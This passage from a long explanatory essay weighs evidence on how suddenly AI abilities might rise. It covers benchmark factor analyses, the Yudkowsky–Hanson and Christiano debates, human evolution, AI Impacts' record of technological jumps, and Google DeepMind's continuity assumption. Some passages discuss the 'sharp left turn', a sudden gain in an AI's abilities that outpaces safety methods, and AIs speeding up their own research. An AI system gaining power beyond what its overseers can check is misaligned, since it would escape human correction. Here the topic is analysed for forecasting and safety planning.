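Epoch AI's analysis also found a weaker second component. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer to do office work, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest. The component is only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic was trying to build. Epoch AI reads it as slight evidence that a company's work on coding agents does not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics.

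Krakauer goes further and argues that models have been specialising beneath the general factor. The first component accounts for 92% of the variation on his five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released over the following six months. However, he had only seven models in each period, and no second factor passed his significance test in either. The later models also scored much higher on average, and scores bunch together near the top of a test, which can lower the correlations without any specialisation.

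He also reports that most correlations turn negative once he removes the first component, and he takes this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But removing the component creates much of this pattern mathematically. The five tests have almost equal weight in it, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a strength on one test requires a weakness elsewhere. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

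All these analyses describe how models differ from one another, so they cannot detect a weakness that every model shares. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every model scored near zero, which left almost no variation for a factor analysis. There can therefore be a strong common factor among models even if their abilities look very uneven next to a person's. Astra's later result showed that such a gap can narrow quickly, but the score alone does not show whether general reasoning improved or OpenAI worked on this kind of task.

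### One factor without one mechanism

Test scores can show a common factor even when no common ability exists, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out for human tests in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills of equal importance and each test draws on a random 70 of them. Any two tests will share about 49 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 49/70, or 0.7. By the formula above, the first component of five such tests accounts for 76% of the variation, which is about what researchers find for language models.

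Hanson made a similar reply about human intelligence in 2011. He suggested that mental abilities might correlate because people differ in some overall resource of brain chemistry, while high-IQ and low-IQ brains share the same architecture. Computing power is an obvious candidate for such a resource in AI. A developer with more of it can train a larger model on more text, which includes law, chemistry and computer code. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) accounts for about a quarter of the variation in general ability, with the largest gains among small models.

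The passage of time has a similar effect, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting each benchmark's average improvement over time. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, so improvement over time doesn't fully explain them. But the correction doesn't remove differences in size, data and budget, which can be large even between models released in the same month.

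Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because developers are spending heavily on specialised training data. But developers would also be expected to spend this way if training on many specialised tasks taught a model to handle new ones, so the spending is weak evidence for the contingent world.

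A strong common factor is about as probable on Hanson's picture as on Yudkowsky's, so finding one barely favours either. Researchers would get better evidence by training a model further in one field only and testing it in unrelated fields. Large gains everywhere would favour a core ability, and gains confined to the trained field would favour separate skills. Epoch AI suggests a version that outsiders could attempt by finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into the training data and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which benchmarks would be unusual for them.

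### What language models did to both pictures

Large language models combine a fairly simple architecture with knowledge they get by training on an enormous quantity of human writing. Most use the transformer, a neural-network design that also works for images and speech.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since the systems that succeeded did not use its hand-written facts. He was also right that one general method could replace much separate engineering. But he estimated in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer of the time, and actual progress took far more computing power. Hanson's 2011 forecast that the abilities of superintelligences would come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources" fits that progress much better. Hanson was also closer to right about sharing, because laboratories settled on similar designs and an improvement found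 in one place often works in another.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has to give up his forecast. Yudkowsky has since said that AI uses so much computing power because of its researchers' limits, not because computer science requires it. People learn to reason from far less text than a language model needs, so someone may still find a more efficient core. Byrnes expects a new paradigm of roughly this kind. Hanson can answer that whoever finds such a core will still need content, which competitors will also have.

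That answer is weaker than it was in 2008. Hanson expected content to slow a newcomer down because people had to accumulate it bit by bit, and Lenat's team was typing it in by hand. Language models showed that a general learning method can absorb much of it automatically from existing text. If somebody found a much better learner, the content would already be available, and the main remaining constraints would be the supply of computing power and knowledge nobody has written down.

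## Evidence from evolution: humans and other apes

As far as anyone knows, evolution has produced a mind capable of science and industry only once. Some people argue that this case supports sudden AI progress. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, recently by evolutionary standards. Since then the human brain has grown to three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but its basic layout has changed little. Yet more than eight billion people now live in almost every climate on Earth, while a few hundred thousand chimpanzees survive in African forests that people could cut down. If such a modest change in the brain had such a large effect, the argument goes, a modest change in an AI might do the same.

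### What Yudkowsky infers from brain growth

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky grants that we can learn little from the fourfold difference in brain size alone, because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is probably in how their brains work. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ancestral brain had been enough to produce humans, they would have appeared much sooner.

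His main claim is that improving the brains of human ancestors did not become steadily harder. If it had, the fossil record should show progress slowing down, but he sees brain size rising at a steady or slightly increasing rate. If improvement had become harder, he would also expect other species to have nearly caught up with humans, just as millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest.

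He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and free the energy for other uses, just as someone whose rooms are bright enough would use efficient light bulbs to spend less on lighting. Human ancestors instead evolved larger brains, so extra thinking must have become more valuable as their brains improved.

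One complication is that natural selection may have acted much more strongly on brains once early humans competed mainly by their wits. A large gap in ability could then come from a large amount of selection, with quite ordinary returns to each improvement. Yudkowsky accepts this, but he argues that the returns cannot have become tiny. If a mutation raises its bearer's average number of offspring by a fraction $s$ in a population of $N$, then roughly

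$$\text{chance of spreading to everyone} = 2s, \qquad \text{generations needed} = \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

A mutation with a 3% fitness advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, which takes about 875 generations. If the advantage is only 0.1%, the chance falls to 0.2% and the spread takes about 26,000 generations, or about 650,000 years. Brains could hardly have improved as they did through mutations that weak.

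This supports the conclusion that returns did not fall sharply as humans evolved. It does not show that one small change transformed a chimpanzee-like mind. Yudkowsky came closer to making that stronger claim in 2021.

### What changed between apes and people

The best evidence about the physical brain comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues. They dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei of neurons and count a sample. In a 2009 study of four men's brains, they found an average of 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. They estimate that a chimpanzee has about 28 billion. By neuron count, then, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's.

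Neuron counts alone do not explain human abilities. Herculano-Houzel's group counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, nearly all of them in the cerebellum. The human cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain involved in planning and reasoning, has about three times as many neurons as the elephant's. But Mortensen and colleagues (2014), using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has almost twice as many cortical neurons as humans.

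AI developers have often more than tripled the computing power behind their models without anything like the leap from apes to humans. Tripling computing power is therefore not generally enough to produce such a leap, though it could still matter a great deal at one particular point, as Yudkowsky would expect.

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half on the same set of tests. On the physical tests, which covered space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, which covered learning from others, communicating and understanding intentions, the children got about 74% right and the apes about 35%. The comparison somewhat favours the children, because members of their own species tested them.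 But the children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tests, so it is hard to attribute the social gap to the testers alone.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe most of their power to knowledge accumulated over generations. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose last members ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They had ordinary human brains but lacked the cultural knowledge needed to live there. They ate a local fern, nardoo, without preparing it as the Yandruwandha people did, which probably left a toxin in it. Burke and Wills died, but a third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

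Other apes have some of the ingredients of culture. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a puzzle box that none of them solved in three months. After the researchers taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups to solve it, 14 others learned the skill. In *Extensive compositionality in bonobos* (2025), Berthet and colleagues analysed 700 recordings of wild bonobos and found four ways of combining calls in which the meaning of the whole depends on the parts. The difference between humans and other apes looks more like a large increase in how much culture accumulates than something entirely new.

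### One history on two axes

How sudden the human leap looks depends on what is measured. Brain volume grew from about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago to about 1,350 today, doubling on average in almost two million years. Growth did not speed up near the end. If anything, brains have stayed the same size or shrunk slightly since the last ice age.

A graph of population is nearly flat for most of the same period. Rough estimates put the human population 12,000 years ago at about four million. It has since doubled eleven times to reach eight billion, once every 1,100 years on average, though the last few doublings came much faster. Energy use climbs even more steeply at the end and has grown roughly thirtyfold since 1800.

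Humans with brains of roughly modern size had existed for some 300,000 years when farming began, and for most of that time they were scarce. An observer could not have predicted farming or industry from their brains alone, and would have seen little sign of either in their population until farming had begun.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how to read this delay. Christiano thought the obvious prediction was that cultural evolution would overtake biological evolution once it became equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory that had happened. He considered 10,000 years a very short time in evolutionary terms, and thought the equivalent for AI might be a month between mediocre and great self-improvement.

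Converting evolutionary time into AI time can give almost any answer, depending on the period chosen. The 300,000 years since modern-sized brains appeared are about 5% of the time since the split from chimpanzees, and 5% of the 70 years since AI research began is three and a half years. On the same scale, the 10,000 years since farming began would correspond to about six weeks. We have no biological evidence for which conversion is right, or that any such conversion makes sense.

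### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks the human leap has an explanation that does not apply to AI development, in an argument that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for designing technology, doing science or building up culture. It favoured abilities that suited their way of life and only partly overlapped with these, so it would not be surprising if simple changes could make a chimpanzee much better at technology.

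The abilities that selection favours can also change quickly when a species or its surroundings change. Christiano says AI development as a whole won't see similar shifts, because developers always want useful systems. He grants that such shifts often happen during the training of a single model.

One objection is that natural selection always favours survival and reproduction, and technology turned out to be extremely good for both. Christiano answers that selection does not favour traits because they will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge, even if their group gains a great deal.

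He argues that the quantity under selection changes gradually, while other quantities can change suddenly, and that the human leap happened in one of the others. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so it should rise more smoothly. If a general reasoning ability is valuable, he expects a weak form of it to appear early, because developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it.

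Christiano adds that the prior probability of this story limits how much we can learn from the human case. Let $p$ be the probability, judged beforehand, that his story is right. If it is, we should expect a leap like the human one whether or not intelligence is naturally jumpy, so the probability of the leap is at least $p$ even if intelligence is not jumpy. If intelligence is jumpy, the probability is at most 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most

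$$\frac{1}{p}$$

Evidence from human evolution can at most double the odds that intelligence is jumpy if $p$ is one half, or multiply them by up to ten if $p$ is one tenth. Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away the few awkward cases available often do not deserve high prior probabilities, so in effect he would choose a smaller $p$.

His main answer in their exchange is that human evolution is evidence about which minds are possible. The brains of early humans evolved for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and later turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. Since evolution adds only a limited number of genes at a time, he argues, some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up a great many fields at once, including ones like nuclear engineering that selection did not have to favour.

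Both men could be right, because a small change with large effects may exist and developers who keep testing for usefulness may still find weaker versions of it first. Yudkowsky says the curve should look somewhat different when people aim at generality, and that an AI could plausibly become general while it is still weaker than the first humans were. He doubts that this would lead to years of economic growth before somebody builds a much stronger version. Christiano's argument depends on the intermediate systems being useful for long enough to matter, and the history of apes doesn't show that they will be.

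### Whether developers would overlook a simple change

Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two questions. The first is whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and he gives a 50% probability that they would have. The second is whether humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs, and he gives a 30% probability that they will. He uses "simple change" to mean roughly one that 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce.

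He considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. Culture may be of little use without better general and social skills (40%), selection may not have favoured it directly (45%), or it may have been too complex for them to acquire (15%). Only the explanation about selection fits Christiano's argument well. The others suggest that a gradual rise in one ability can cause a sudden rise in another, even when somebody is trying to improve the second ability.

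Ngo illustrates this with copying errors. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $f$, and the chain ends at the first failure, its average length is

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Raising $f$ from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 links to 20, and raising it to 99% gives 100. When a skill lasts longer, more people have a chance to improve it. Slightly better memory and attention could therefore have caused a much larger increase in accumulated knowledge.

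Ngo points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). Developers might also train for whatever is easiest to measure and hope that wider abilities follow, as they did when GPT-3 picked up many other skills while learning to predict text. Such training could produce an important ability that nobody was aiming at, for much the same reason that evolution did.

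If the two questions were independent, Ngo's figures would give only a 15% chance that the answer to both is yes, but he moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, partly because the subject is so speculative. The 15% figure would also be unfair to Christiano, since developers can overlook many simple changes without causing a large jump. A large jump would require them to miss an important change for so long that it had enormous effects when somebody finally tried it. Ngo grants that an incomplete AI system can still be valuable because people can fill the gaps in its abilities, while an animal has to do everything it needs to survive.

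### Pope's objection

The most direct attack on the analogy is Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad gain in an AI's abilities that outpaces safety methods. Pope argues that human evolution involved two levels of learning. Genes changed slowly over generations, while each brain learned quickly during its lifetime. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died.

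He assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each step of biological evolution. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters their shared culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. This estimate is very rough because it equates one update in a brain with one generation of selection. But such a difference in speed explains how human power could grow rapidly without a sudden improvement in individual brains.

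Pope finds no comparable waste in AI training that a change like the emergence of human culture could eliminate. Developers use most of their computing power for large training runs, rather than training billions of small learners and deleting what each has learned. They train each new model from scratch, but reusing the old work would save little computing power. If each model uses ten times as much computing power as the one before it, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the latest.

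Quintin Pope's argument removes the human case as evidence for either side, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through AIs that contribute to AI research or gather their own training data. He expects this takeoff to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study in advance.

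In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit objected to the biology in Pope's argument. Animals can pass useful things to their offspring without genes, as beavers do when they leave dams behind. Many species have found some way around the genetic bottleneck, so it would be surprising if getting past it were enough to produce an enormous gain. The chimpanzees with the puzzle box support his objection, because they too can pass on skills that they fail to invent. Pope therefore still has to explain why culture took off in humans and not in other apes, and the explanation may involve a change in the brain after all.

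His claim about AI is less vulnerable to this objection, but it depends on how AIs learn. A comment under Pope's post describes a fast takeoff in which somebody gets language models to learn reliably on their own. The precedent is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play within days. If a deployed model loses most of what it learned during a task once the task ends, a way to keep and combine those lessons would resemble the beginning of culture. The gain would probably be smaller than the one humans got from culture, because language models already start with much of human culture in their training data.

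### A sample of one

Human evolution is a single case. It rules out the claim that going from an ape-like mind to a human one always takes a hundred times as much hardware, but it cannot show how often small changes have effects this large. It is a weak basis for a forecast unless one thinks technology is an even worse guide.

Human evolution may also be an unrepresentative example, since only a species that made this leap could be arguing about it. The leap may have been extremely unlikely, and apes on almost every other planet that has them may never have made it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* responds with an analogy. Suppose many people each have five hours to pick five locks, and every lock usually takes much longer than that. The few who succeed will tend to have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, whether it normally takes ten hours or a hundred. If the step from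 early human ancestors to modern humans had been that improbable, it should have taken up a sizeable share of the history of life. It took a few million years out of nearly four billion, so it was probably not extremely unlikely.

Human evolution is a poorer guide to whether one AI project would leave the rest behind. Yudkowsky points out that human ancestors kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees because their useful mutations could not spread to another species. AI companies, however, can hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and copy each other's products.

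## The history of technology and the choice of reference class

Human evolution is a single case, but people have recorded the progress of ships, weapons and buildings for centuries. If new inventions rarely put a field far ahead of its earlier trend, we have some reason to expect the same of AI. Anyone using this history has to count the jumps without favouring the famous ones, and explain why AI should be compared with technologies such as ships and telegraphs rather than with human evolution.

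### AI Impacts' search for jumps

The most thorough count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), written mainly by Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. They collected about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, they also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a measure with usable records, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day. They set many suggestions aside because they could not find the data.

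Researchers who examined 38 trends found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 39 of these were equal to at least a hundred years. Only 14 of those 39 were robust, meaning that they departed from a clear trend. Ten events caused all 14, since some events produced jumps on more than one measure.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
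| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
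| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that several of these jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but they could not compete for the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Ballistic missiles had an even sharper threshold. They coast for most of their flight, so a missile must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the first to cross was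 bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone could have predicted this jump by watching the speed of rockets, but not by watching only the transatlantic record.

The jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons had more than one unusual cause. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, and an early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth spending an enormous sum to build one. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so this case involved a threshold too.

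Other jumps on the list mattered much less in practice. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The first telegraph cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

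Some famous inventions caused no robust jump. Penicillin did not push American syphilis deaths below their trend, because deaths were already falling quickly. The researchers also found no jump of ten years or more in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or from AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. These were the only two AI trends they examined.

Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconduction, for example, went from rising by 0.41 kelvin a year to rising by 5.7. She calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a warning that its rate of progress may also have changed.

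### From suspected jumps to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large and robust jump. This figure shouldn't be taken as the chance that AI will have one, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped. The researchers say it could at best inform an upper bound. Even that bound would be rough, because they studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

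Nuño Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* reduces this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Sempere read about each technology and judged that 12 (24%) had a big jump. He guessed that a third of these would pass the stricter test for large and robust jumps, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%.

A member of the AI Impacts team offered a partial check on that guess. The team had investigated seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere listed as plausible big jumps, and had found a large and robust jump in three. If the same share held for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have had such a jump. But seven cases are very few, and Sempere warns that someone interested in jumps, as he is, may see too many of them.

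The base rate for jumps also depends on whether they are counted per year or as a share of progress. Grace reports that large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% a year per trend, or about 1% a decade, but supplied 14% of the total progress in an average trend. An estimate of whether AI will jump in the next ten years should therefore start near 1%. The dispute over takeoff, however, is mostly about whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability, in a jump. An estimate of that should start closer to 14%, and then be lowered because of how AI Impacts chose the trends.

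Neither figure makes the chance of a jump negligible. Grace came to think that large jumps are more common than she had believed, though still not very common. Sempere raised his estimate from about 10% for technologies in general to about 30% for AI, and he says he did this by judgement, not by a principled method.

### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

At least one major developer relies on this record in its safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AGI. One of its five core assumptions is "approximate continuity", which means that general AI abilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. If this is right, the company can test its safety methods as abilities improve and prepare for the next few increases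 in scale, rather than for an arbitrarily powerful AI that might appear at any time.

Shah and colleagues do not assume that progress will be smooth over time. Suppose that ability rises by one unit whenever research effort doubles, and that automated researchers multiply the effort by 1,000 within a month. Ability would then rise by about ten units that month. This is consistent with DeepMind's assumption, but it would leave people almost no time to react, so they expect AI systems to do much of the safety work by then.

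Their argument from history begins with the observation that when thousands of researchers work towards one goal, they split it into smaller problems. If the goal requires all the solutions together, a leap on one problem achieves little until progress on the others catches up. If the contributions simply add up, the lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel out. For example, the total of 100 equal and independent contributions varies only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as a single contribution does. They conclude that large jumps should be rare wherever people put great effort into improving something, and they cite AI Impacts' findings as a test.

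The findings support this less firmly than they suggest. They cite AI Impacts for the conclusion that the base rate is relatively low. That conclusion matches a passage in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which the group wrote when it had verified only about five jumps, before the full investigation led Grace to raise her estimate. She also lists it as an open question whether jumps are rarer where people put more effort directly into improving a measure.

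Her categories offer some evidence on that question. AI Impacts distinguishes product features, such as a ship's size, from performance measures, which come close to the product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a gin can process. Eleven of the 16 features had a large jump, but none of the six performance measures did. If performance measures jumped as often as the trends in general, the chance of finding none in six would be about 5%. This favours DeepMind's argument, although the six trends are a small, non-random sample.

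The two groups also measure jumps differently. AI Impacts measures progress against time, while DeepMind measures it against the resources invested. The atomic bomb was a jump over time partly because spending on new explosives rose so sharply, and it would look smaller relative to that spending. A participant in the discussion of Sempere's post doubted that AI could see a similar surge. He estimated that an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have cost about $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. The computing power behind AI was growing so fast that even this ten-thousandfold increase would have been less than four years ahead of the trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

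Shah and colleagues accept a sudden gain if the AI does not go straight from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, if such gains are rare enough to handle one by one, and if they affect only a narrow ability. An AI that suddenly improves at one thing will usually still lack other abilities it needs to carry out a dangerous plan. They add that recent AI progress fits this pattern. Average scores across many tests have been fairly predictable, and the researchers found only a few tasks on which a new model went from chance to over 90%.

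The plan makes a larger exception for a new paradigm, meaning a way of building AI that does not rest on today's large-scale learning and search. If one took over, the plan says, its approach would need a fundamental rethink. The plan also allows for a jump from a radically new training technique within the current paradigm, but considers this unlikely. It also raises the concern that outsiders might find a way to get much more out of a model the company has already released, suddenly giving many users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

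The counterargument they find most compelling is that AI may have thresholds of its own. For instance, a system may gain many abilities at once when it can reason coherently for long enough. They answer that other technologies have thresholds too and that jumps are still rare. But aeroplanes, missiles and nuclear weapons all jumped when they crossed a threshold. We need to know how often technologies with such a threshold jump, and we cannot infer this from the overall rarity of jumps.

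### Growth modes and normal technology

Hanson draws his comparison from the whole economy. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fits estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew roughly a hundred times as fast in each mode as in the one before. If the next transition follows the same pattern, the doubling time of the world economy will fall from fifteen years to about two months.

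On this comparison, the next change would be a change in the growth rate, not a sudden jump in output. But three growth modes give only two transitions to learn from, and estimates of output before farming are little better than guesses.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades because organisations change slowly. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Their argument is mainly about how fast AI will change the world. A laboratory could still make a sudden advance that the economy took many years to absorb.

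In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers' permission. Members of the two camps later wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Their remaining disagreement was largely about whether and when such an AGI would arrive. Whether electricity is a good comparison therefore depends on what AI will be able to do, which is much of what the comparison was supposed to help predict.

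### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners have different death rates, and a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to all three classes. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency, and concludes that probabilities are always relative to some condition. If so, a 5% chance of a jump given that AI is a technology and a 60% chance given that AI is a new kind of mind could both be correct.

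People who have to act still need a single number. For a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons, the natural solution is to look for statistics on other people who fit that description. The same approach fails for AI because no past technology could do most intellectual work. Each feature added to make the reference class more like AI leaves fewer cases in it.

Many people call any comparison with past cases "the outside view", and a forecast from the details of the present case "the inside view". Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that the first term now covers too many different methods, including reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for suspected bias and a general distrust of strange ideas. Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecasting model appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He estimates that only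 about a fifth of the people who use the term mean a reference class, and he objects that the others rely on that method's good reputation.

He would reserve "reference class" for a larger sample of closely similar cases and call everything else an analogy. By that standard, human evolution and Hanson's two transitions are analogies. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay similarly says that calling Hanson's model an outside view overstated the strength of the reasoning. AI Impacts' trends are numerous enough to qualify as a reference class, but people disagree about whether they are similar enough.

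A critical reviewer of the essay replied that people misuse plenty of good terms, and that it is enough to ask what someone means by this one. Another reader kept the two terms because they mark a real difference between forecasting from patterns and forecasting from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice very sensible but stood by his own.

### Comparing evolution and technology

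People defend a reference class by arguing that its cases have causes like those at work in AI, that it includes many cases, that people designed them deliberately, or that the forecaster chose the class before knowing what it would show. Evolution meets only the first of these criteria, and only in part. It produced general intelligence, but only once and without a designer, and everyone who proposes the comparison already knows how human history turned out.

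The history of technology provides dozens of cases, with designers, budgets and competitors much like those in AI. But AI systems, unlike bridges, already help to build their successors. AI Impacts does only moderately well at choosing its reference class beforehand. It published its question and its method of measurement, but it searched for suspected jumps. Sempere's list is better in this respect because other people compiled it for another purpose.

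The presence of a designer is usually an argument for gradual progress, since designers will build and sell a weaker version first if it is useful. But designers can also skip the intermediate versions whenever they have the money and see a reason to. Natural selection could enlarge the brain only by small steps, each of which had to work, whereas Isambard Kingdom Brunel could decide to build a ship five times as heavy as any before it.

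Since neither class is clearly better, many forecasters use both and take a weighted average. Suppose that technology suggests a 5% chance of a large jump in AI and evolution suggests 60%. If $w$ is the weight on technology, then

$$P(\text{jump}) = 0.05\,w + 0.60\,(1 - w)$$

A forecaster who puts a weight of 0.9 on technology and 0.1 on evolution gets 10.5%. One who uses 0.4 and 0.6 gets 38%. They agree about every historical case and about what each class implies, but the first forecaster would need new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about five to reach 38%.

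Better historical research would do little to close the gap. If someone showed that jumps in technology are twice as common as both forecasters had thought, their 5% estimate would become 10%, raising the first forecast from 10.5% to 15% and the second from 38% to 40%. The forecasts differ mainly because of the weights, which come from intuition rather than any data set. Kokotajlo notes that neither forecasting tournaments nor Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for studying them, support the practice of averaging different methods with intuitive weights.

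### Whether a causal account could set the weights

The weights are easier to defend if they represent beliefs about how AI works. The 0.4 could be the probability that AI progress has the same kind of causes as progress in ships and chess programs. The 0.6 could be the probability that some small change can open up many abilities at once, as it may have done in human ancestors. Evidence can then change the weights. If the second forecaster observes something twice as probable under the first account as under the second, the weight on technology rises from 0.4 to about 0.57, and the forecast falls from 38% to about 29%.

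Christiano's argument about what evolution selected for is a causal account of this kind, and it implies that evolution deserves little weight as a precedent for AI. AI Impacts' comparison of product features with product performance offers some support from outside AI, because the large jumps were in quantities that were not the main point of the product. Yudkowsky's account implies a much higher weight, because he thinks the human leap reveals something about intelligence itself. A causal account can therefore justify a weighting only to someone who already accepts the account.

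A good enough causal account would also make the reference class unnecessary. In 1955, an engineer who understood ballistics needed to know only how fast a missile must travel to cross an ocean and how quickly rockets were approaching that speed, not how often transatlantic speed records had jumped. Nobody has yet shown which measurement of AI corresponds to rocket speed, or what value it would have to reach.

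## Studies of algorithmic progress: few large insights or many small ones

AI developers can build a better model by training it with more computing power or by finding a better training method. Researchers call improvements in method algorithmic progress and usually measure it by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same performance. The history of these improvements is the most direct evidence of how lumpy AI research is, meaning how much of the total progress comes from a few large advances.

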